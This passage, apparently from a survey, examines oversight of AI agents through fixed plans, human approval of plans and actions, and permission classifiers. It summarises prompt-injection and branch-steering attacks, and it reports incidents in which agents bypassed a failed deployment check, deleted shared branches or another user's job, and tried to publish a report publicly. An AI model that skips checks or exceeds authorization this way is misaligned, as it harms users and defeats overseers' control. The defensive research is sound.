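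The attack rates provide little evidence of how much protection the data checks add, because the benchmark's attack mostly tries to insert new actions, which the fixed plan already prevents. Girrens and Wang say that the benchmark only weakly tests false values that stay in memory until a later request. The 27-point loss in the multi-request test is therefore easier to establish than the benefit of the data checks.

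Part of the loss may come from SPA's coarse rules. SPA sets one minimum trust level for each tool and rejects a call if any argument falls below it. If the email tool required trusted input, SPA would block an email sending the boss a schedule from an untrusted calendar, even though the user supplied the boss's address. FIDES and Prudentia can set a separate requirement for each argument, so they could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. The email could still contain false information, but the attacker could not choose who received it. Girrens and Wang suggest setting requirements for each argument in future systems.

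SPA showed that a planner can reuse earlier results without reading them. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 95% of the time without the data checks and 90% of the time with them. Showing the stored values to the planner raised completion by only three points, to 65.9%. Also hiding the names and descriptions of the installed tools, as ACE does, was much more damaging. About three-quarters of those runs failed because SPA could not match the tools the planner had imagined to real ones, and single-request completion without data checks dropped to 14%.

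### When the attack resembles the task

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a control that limits an agent's authority for a session without fixing its steps. The user's task determines which types of action the agent may take, and further rules forbid certain combinations. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents or to send external email, but not both.

Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already taken over the model. A test program waited for the agent's first legitimate tool call and then inserted the attacker's call directly. The assumption is severe, but he cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

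Of 609 such attacks on AgentDojo tasks, 18 succeeded. Four succeeded because Muruaga had left a forbidden combination out of the rules. The other 14 used a type of action that the task needed, with 12 creating a calendar event and two changing a scheduled payment. A user who asks an agent to arrange a meeting has to let it create events, and a permission that broad also covers an event the attacker wants.

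A fixed plan would stop an extra calendar event, because the plan allows only the calls it lists. It wouldn't stop the attacker from changing the guests or description of an approved event if those values came from an untrusted email. The report example has the same weakness. The task requires both reading a file and sending an email, so the user's declared purpose would lift any ban on combining them. The control would then allow an email to the wrong address unless the declaration also limited the recipient.

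Muruaga measured task completion separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs of a task and a planted instruction. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person granted those approvals. Because the runs contained planted text, they don't isolate the system's effect on benign work.

### Fixed plans for agents that use a screen

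Planning in advance is much harder for a computer-use agent, which looks at a screen and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The effect of an email-sending tool is clear before the run begins, but a click at a certain position might open a message or delete it, depending on what the screen shows at that moment.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to computer use. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly queries a separate vision model about what is visible, checks the answer against a prediction and chooses a branch. They found that their computer-use plans averaged 41 tool calls, 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo plans. About half of each computer-use plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Someone could inspect such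 a plan before execution, as Foerster and colleagues point out, but reading it would take a long time.

The fixed-plan design reportedly retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the defended agent solved 28.4% of them. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to real work, because an agent that has sent the wrong email or deleted the wrong file can't simply discard that attempt.

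Their reported gain for a small model, UI-TARS, has a similar problem. Completion rose from 24.4% to 29.0% with the defence, but the second figure is based on up to three attempts per task. Both figures also include 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successes by default. Excluding those tasks, UI-TARS solved 60 of 339 without the defence and 51 of 339 on its first attempt with it, so enforcing a fixed plan appears to have slightly reduced the number of tasks it solved.

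A later test shows little sign so far of the improvement in results that Foerster and colleagues expect as planning models get better. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) compared three agents on 400 benign tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The undefended agent completed 55.12% of tasks, the version of CaMeL for computer use 13.17%, and their own system, Secure-CUA, 53.55%.

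Secure-CUA plans one action at a time. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. Secure-CUA first covers the review and any advertisements with labelled placeholders. The planner sees the rest of the page and writes a small program that fetches the review's text and types it into the description field. The review can supply the text but can't change which field it goes into. Secure-CUA then uses the covered version of the screen to find where to click, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click. After the action, the system looks at the new page and writes another program.

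This recovers nearly all the task completion lost under the whole-task plan, but it depends on correct labels. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the website's developer is trustworthy and that the software recognises everything an outsider could have written. Their experiment measured task completion without attacks, and their security claim relies on a proof under those assumptions.

A fixed plan for the whole task has its own security gap, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker who controls part of the screen may mislead the vision model about what the screen shows, so that the engine takes an approved branch in the wrong circumstances. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that a pre-authorized plan is not enough for computer-use agents and that the engine must also protect the data used to select each branch.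 Foerster and colleagues tried checking the vision model's answers against the page's underlying code and against a second model. Some attacks got past both checks, and broadening them caused more false alarms on harmless tasks.

Secure-CUA has a high completion rate, but its plan covers only the next action at any moment, which is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to approve the whole plan. A person could approve each small program but couldn't see at the start that the agent was going to give up something the user needed several steps later.

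## Studies of people who review an agent's plan

Whole-plan approval works as a control only if the person approving the plan notices its faults. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 paid workers from the crowdsourcing platform Prolific used an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model.

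### Editing plans and supervising actions

The assistant wrote a plan of numbered steps, then turned each main step into exactly one tool call. The researchers separately varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they supervised its execution, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. People who could edit the plan were able to add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the run, while for everyone else the plan ran as written. People who supervised the execution could accept each proposed call, give feedback on it or replace it, while for everyone else the calls ran automatically.

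Three of the six plans had a fault. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, so the assistant would make only the first. The credit-card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, and the repair plan ended with a step that matched no available tool. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct result.

| Task | Plan | Fully automatic | Supervised execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
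|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency plan, which could never work as written. Most people still got the wrong result, even though the repair only required splitting one step in two, following a rule explained in the tutorial. On the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and accuracy fell from 95% to 75% when people edited it and the calls then ran automatically.

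The Japan trip task usually failed for a different reason. The plan was correct, but during the run the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who supervised the run could correct this choice, and accuracy rose from 6% to 23%. Reviewing the plan could not have caught the mistake because the assistant had not yet made it. Across all tasks, a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still gave a wrong result, nearly always because of a wrong argument or an invalid call.

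Average accuracy was highest when people took part in both stages, but the lead over full automation was only two points and not statistically significant.

### Trust in faulty plans

After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He, Demartini and Gadiraju compared each answer with their own rating of the plan's quality. Trust is "calibrated" when a person trusts a plan with the top rating of 5 or distrusts a plan with a lower rating:

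calibrated trust = share (yes, quality = 5) + share (no, quality < 5).

People mostly accepted both the correct and the faulty plans. Calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97, depending on the task and group, for the three tasks that began with a correct plan, and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the three that began with a faulty one.

In the fully automatic group, where nobody could change the plans, people trusted the faulty plans 86% of the time and the correct ones 87% of the time. If they had approved the plans they trusted and rejected the rest, they would have stopped 14% of faulty plans and 13% of correct ones, which is about as effective as rejecting plans at random.

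The scoring makes people's judgment look somewhat worse than it was. It counted the credit-card plan as faulty, but 78% of that plan's fully automatic runs ended correctly, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust, because it never worked without editing and 89% of the fully automatic group trusted it.

All three faulty plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan. It does show that a task involving money or a repair booking did not make people suspicious enough to find the faults. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans were persuasive because they were clearly organised and covered most of each request.

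Letting people edit plans did not improve their calibrated trust on any task and worsened it on the alarm task. Editing also increased the mental demand, time pressure and frustration they reported on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Editors were less confident in the plans but no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Some deletions were correct, since the repair plan needed one, but people who delete steps this readily might also delete a required check.

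### From editing to approving

Participants in the experiment could not reject a plan. A customer who can only accept or reject a plan cannot ruin a correct one by rewriting it, as participants did with the alarms. Editing therefore caused the fall from 95% to 75%, which is weak evidence about the effect of approval alone. With approval alone, harmless work would suffer when people rejected correct plans.

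Crowd workers who earn a £0.05 bonus for each good plan or correct result may also be less attentive than customers spending their own money. An airline clerk would know the procedures better but might skim the hundredth plan of the day. A newer model should write fewer faulty plans, but people who rarely see a fault may be less likely to look for one, so the assistant's age matters less than it first appears. A program could easily have detected two of the three faults, a step with two transactions and a step with no matching tool.

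### Planning together with the agent

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, asks users to approve both the whole plan and certain individual actions (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The agent writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit before pressing "Accept". During the run, an "action guard" handles approval of individual actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The engine asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, runs those that never are without asking, and uses a language model to decide when to ask about the rest.

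Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files or code. Another language model simulated the user. Task completion rose from 30.3% without a user to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information, including a human-written plan for solving each task. Completion was 42.6% when the simulated user had no such information but ran on a stronger model.

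These gains can't be credited to joint planning alone. The simulated user commented on the plan, but it also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when the agent had none. The test scored only the final answers, so it did not measure whether a user would notice a harmful plan.

In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for about an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. They often edited plans to add personal preferences, a benefit that cannot be seen in tasks with one fixed answer. Several wanted to approve payments, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website but trusted the answer anyway.

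People can also like planning without getting better results from it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, 2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with an agent, both with and without a planning stage. The finished spreadsheets were similar, but with planning, people made fewer corrections afterwards and rated the tool more highly. The agent kept its plans to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. This made them easy to read but would leave out much of what a reviewer needs to check a required step.

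### Attention to individual actions

People also miss problems when they approve actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

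One group approved every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Outcome | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
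| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve each action took about eight seconds per decision and let through 40% of the unrequested actions. They also blocked 6% of the necessary ones, which adds up when a task needs many actions. If each refusal were independent, they would approve all 11 necessary actions on only about half of the simulated days. The real share is probably higher, because a few cautious people may account for many of the refusals.

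The group with standing rules mostly postponed its decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent later asked about unrequested actions, these people approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because the first group saw only the actions covered by rules they had set to "ask". People might be readier to decide in advance about a concrete plan, which gives them more to judge than a general rule about spending money.

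Better information can improve these decisions. The display that Hossain and colleagues designed more than halved approvals of unsafe requests, but it also reduced approvals of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%. Reviewers who used the display approved 24% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the same facts in a chronological log approved 33%. That difference could be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to have come from giving reviewers the facts rather than from how the display presented them.

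Reviewers can put in more effort and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no obvious failure. People were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. If an engine asks reviewers how sure they are, their answers would therefore be weak evidence of whether the work is sound.

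### When to ask for a decision

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model to schedule checks during an agent's run. It balances the time spent on each check against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, participants finished 13.54% faster with this schedule than when they checked only at the end, and 39 preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment did not include approval before the run, so it does not show whether an operator should review the plan or the actions.

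*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that comparison. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, some of them based on plans. Agents attempted fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. This fits the trip to Japan, where someone still had to catch a bad choice during the run even though the plan was sound. But the four strategies differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved, so the results do not isolate the effect of approving a plan instead of individual actions.

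### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares plan-level and action-level approval with everything else held constant. A suitable experiment would have four groups using the same agent on the same tasks. One group would approve nothing, one the plan, one each consequential action, and one both. The combined group matters because software developers already plan with their agents, monitor them during the run and review the results afterwards (Dhanorkar, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*).

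Most of the tasks should be harmless and have sound plans, so that participants don't learn to expect a fault every time. The rest should include different kinds of fault. In the airline's case, one plan could cancel a customer's seat before looking for another, which is easy to see in the plan but not in a request to approve the cancellation. In another task, the plan could be sound but the agent could put the wrong booking number into the call, which only participants approving individual actions could catch. A third plan could omit the flown-status check.

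Participants should be able to approve or reject a plan, and a rejection should trigger a fixed procedure, such as offering one revised plan. Editing needs a separate test, which could follow the design of *SHRIMP* (2026). Its 35 participants each directed a robot under three conditions: without seeing a plan, with a plan they could read, and with a plan they could also edit.

The researchers would need to measure how many faults people caught, how many sound plans or actions they refused, the total time including any waiting, and compliant success. They would also need far more people than most of these studies had. They would need about 450 independent decisions on faulty cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the 33% versus 24% in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. If each person made several decisions, they would need more decisions in total.

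## Evidence from deployed systems and recorded workflows

Few publicly shared workflows make a language model wait for a person. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 templates for n8n, an open-source platform where people automate work by connecting steps in a diagram. One step might receive an email, the next might use a language model to classify it, and a third might send a reply. Users had published the templates for others to copy, and every template had a language-model component.

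### How often a person approves the model's output

The researchers followed the connections from each model step for up to six steps to see whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message or writing to a database. They then looked for human approval along the way. A step counted as approval only if it was of a type built for approval or contained an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words like "review" and "confirm" were not enough, because they may only describe the task.

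| Between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval on at least one route | 167 | 2.8% |
| Workflow logic only, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Neither | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No route to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.2% |

In 68.3% of the templates, model output could reach an outside service with no detected approval. Of the 4,268 templates with a route to an outside action, 3.9% had an approval on at least one route.

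Tang and colleagues checked 200 templates by hand and found no errors. If they drew those at random, the detector could still have missed approvals in about 1.5% of templates, which would raise the human-gated share from 2.8% to a little over 4%. The 2.8% figure may also be too high, because a template with an approval step on one route counts as human-gated even if its other routes have none.

A missing approval is not always dangerous. For example, a template that saves a draft reply in Gmail still requires a person to send it. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company could add an approval before using one. The files show how people designed these workflows, but not what happened when anyone ran them.

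Some templates also continue when data is missing. Among the explicit error settings, 1,575 made a step produce output even without its normal data, while only 111 stopped the run with an error. In the airline's workflow, the first kind of setting could let a cancellation go ahead without a flown-status result, unless a later step checked for one.

### What current products enforce

Products differ in what the person approves and in what makes the agent wait.

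| Product | What the person approves | What makes the agent wait | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan mode | The plan | Software that blocks edits | Software does not hold later actions to the plan |
| Claude Code, "ask" rules | Each matching action | Software, in every mode | Actions that no rule names |
| Cloudflare's workflow gate | One task or tool operation | Software | The developer must handle an expired request |
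| PegasusAI Studio | The submission of a workflow | The coding agent's permission software | The agent runs with the user's credentials |

Claude Code's plan mode seems to have changed from an instruction into a software control. When the programmer Armin Ronacher inspected it in December 2025, the file-editing tools were still available during planning, and the only restriction he found was a prompt telling the model not to change anything except the plan file (*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, 2025). He may have missed a check outside the prompts, because an older Anthropic page, *SDK Permissions*, described plan mode as limited to read-only tools. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Some commands can still run during planning if a second model, called the classifier, approves them.

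The plan Ronacher found was an ordinary text file, which the agent read and then worked from. So although the software makes the agent wait for approval of the plan, whether the agent then follows it depends on the model.

Claude Code also has stricter controls on individual actions. A user can write an "ask" rule for a particular tool, and the rule applies even in the mode that skips other permission prompts. When the agent runs unattended in that mode, Claude Code denies any call that would still need a prompt.

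Developers who build on Claude Code can mark a custom tool "always_ask". But Anthropic explains that in automatic, planning and bypass modes, Claude Code can approve the call before the developer's own approval function runs. A developer who relied on the setting's name could believe that a required approval was in place when it wasn't.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare offers an approval gate that can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives the example of a program that validates an expense claim, waits up to seven days for approval and then processes the claim. The approval covers one operation, which software holds until a person approves it.

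The developer still has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. One of Cloudflare's code samples checks whether an approval arrived and stops with an error if it did not. The basic expense sample has no such check. If a wait returns nothing when it expires, as the first sample implies, the basic program would process the expense without approval.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes PegasusAI Studio, a system that helps scientists build workflows and run them on shared computers. Coding agents may edit files in the user's project without asking, but submitting a workflow always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. Approving that single action can start a whole plan. One submission, for an analysis of gravitational waves, ran 350 jobs.

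Studio sets this rule in the coding agents' own permission systems. The agent holds the user's scheduler credential, so if it got around the prompt, it could submit the job without approval. Studio reduces this risk by requiring approval for writes outside the project folders, where an agent might change its own permission settings.

In the most demanding example, the agent succeeded even though it needed the user's approval. It was rebuilding the software behind the first image of a black hole, and its first two runs failed. With the user's approval, it repaired the software and resubmitted the workflow, which finished all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. But Thareja and colleagues chose their own examples, and most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators.

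Some companies recommend plan approval as a working practice. GitLab advises teams to make the plan the main point of human review, because a later code review rarely reverses a bad approach. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers to correct the plan before the agent writes code. Engineers can still skip this step unless their team's tools require it.

### How users respond to approval requests

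Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of plans. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approval of individual actions at 93%.

The contrast suggests that people take plans more seriously than single actions, whereas people in the laboratory readily accepted faulty plans. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. If people independently rejected each action 3% of the time, they would object to at least one action in 39% of plans with 16 actions. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for a revision. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many of those tasks the agent later finished.

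Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. About half of active command-line users have created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 62% of users have either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it by interrupting rather than by approving each action.

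Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline within a session is what one would expect if they had stopped reading the requests.

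Anthropic responded by moving most of these decisions from the user to the classifier. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews risky actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. When it blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

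An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees. At that rate, a run of 100 harmless actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if errors were independent. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another route, so most false blocks would only require a retry. The same version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorized.

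Business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Of the deployment figures, this comes closest to measuring how much action-level approval reduces output in ordinary work, but it can't establish the size of that effect because these customers chose to adopt auto mode and may have been more productive already. A pull request can also be wrong or unnecessary. All of these figures come from a company promoting its own replacement for manual approval.

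### Reusing 271,035 recorded decisions

Guarded Commits can spare reviewers some work by reusing their earlier decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the possible savings from records of 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations from Wikimedia and 1,447 suggestions from a writing assistant.

The researchers replayed the records in order. Whenever a case exactly matched an earlier one on a fixed set of features, the system reused the earlier decision, and the researchers compared it with the person's actual decision. In a second version, fixed rules also let two kinds of cases skip review: code changes that touched only documentation, and short, low-risk translations that passed checks on terminology and structure.

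| Work | Reviews avoided by reuse | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement across all cases, with rules | Disagreement among avoided reviews, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 25.0% | 10.6% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% | 27.6% | About 38% |

For code, reusing decisions saved almost nothing on its own, because the project, the change and the test results all had to match. The documentation rule accounted for most of the savings and rarely contradicted a reviewer. The writing assistant had no rule, so its figures are the same in both versions. Its 72% is less impressive than it looks, because more than a third of the reused decisions differed from the writer's actual choice.

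The translation rule failed. It avoided a further 8.2% of reviews, but people had decided differently from the rule in about 63% of those cases. A keyword search of all 25,004 disagreements in these cases found 1,768 in which an editor had smoothed awkward wording and 1,531 in which an editor had moved phrases. The rule did not check for either problem. The search left 86% of the disagreements unexplained.

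Disagreement between the system and human reviewers is an imperfect measure of error. An editor may have changed an acceptable translation for taste, and a reviewer may have approved a bad code change that the system then approved too. The consequences of errors also differ, since a team can usually reverse a code change, but a bad translation is already public.

The replay shows that a system could build approval records from real work and trace bad decisions to one rule. In all 252,386 cases with a saved document, the reconstructed document matched the recorded one. The replay doesn't show that Guarded Commits would improve anything, because the people in the records had already made their decisions, no agent tried to get around the check, and the researchers did not compare it with a working approval system. The records also lacked proof of the reviewers' authority, which Guarded Commits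 requires before it reuses a decision, so it could reuse fewer decisions in practice. A replay also can't measure how many harmless tasks an agent would finish under the system.

### Two diagnosis systems in production

Qiu and colleagues report results from live use of Alibaba's Source Code Agent, whose fixed programs diagnose Java servers that run out of memory and sort crash reports from an Android app. Each program only writes a draft ticket, which a person reviews.

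| Measure | Java servers | Android crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | About 40 groups of errors a week | About 800 groups of crashes a day |
| Time to a reviewed draft, before | About 30 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Time to a reviewed draft, after | About 5 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Main error, before and after | Unsafe memory copies: about 6 a quarter, then none | False-positive tickets: about 30%, then 8% |

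The fall in unsafe memory copies, meaning those made while the server is still handling live traffic, is the best production evidence for a required step. If unsafe copies had continued at random at about six a quarter, only about one quarter in 400 would have had none. The mechanism also explains the fall, because the engine now blocks the action that caused the harm.

Before the program existed, engineers followed written steps, so some of the six unsafe copies a quarter may have been human mistakes. Qiu and colleagues add that an agent free to choose its own steps occasionally made the same mistake. At 40 groups of errors a week, six a quarter would be only about 1% of cases.

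It is less clear what the fall in false positives means for task completion. The Android program stops and passes a case to a person if it can't match the crash to a place in the source code, and it doesn't issue a ticket without a suspect code change. Both checks prevent invented explanations, but they also leave some cases unfinished. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many cases went to people or how many of those a less strict system would have diagnosed correctly.

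The time savings can't be credited to enforcement either, because the programs also automated manual work, ran some steps in parallel and searched a library of past cases. The studies compared results before and after at a single company, without a control group. For Java errors, engineers accepted about 60% of the drafts unchanged and another 30% after small edits, so the agent's explanations still needed review even though the steps ran in the right order.

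### Incidents in which an agent went too far

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents exceeded what users intended, and has published short, adapted versions of several. Three of these show different limits of an enforced gate.

In the case closest to an ignored freeze, an agent tried to deploy software, a preliminary check failed, and the agent repeated the command with an option that skips verification. Although software ran the check, the agent could turn it off, so obeying it was voluntary. An engine that required a successful check and withheld the skip option would have stopped the second attempt. The engine could not have determined whether the failure was justified, so if the check was faulty, a harmless deployment would have had to wait for a person.

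In another case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. No required step was missing. An approval request listing the shared branches would have given the user a chance to object, but Anthropic's figures suggest that many users would have approved it without reading the list. They might have been more likely to notice a plan that said "delete branches from the shared server".

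The third user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a computing cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. A rule requiring a lookup before deletion would have allowed this, because the agent did the lookup. The engine would have needed to check who owned the job or ask the user to confirm the exact job.

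Enforced controls have also stopped similar actions. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, an agent at Anthropic tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic picked these cases to explain its product, and its accounts give no dates and few details of any damage. The cases show that such failures happen and which control could have interrupted each one, but not how often they happen or whether approval would reduce them overall. The accounts also leave out the harmless deployments, deletions and cancellations that the same controls would have delayed.
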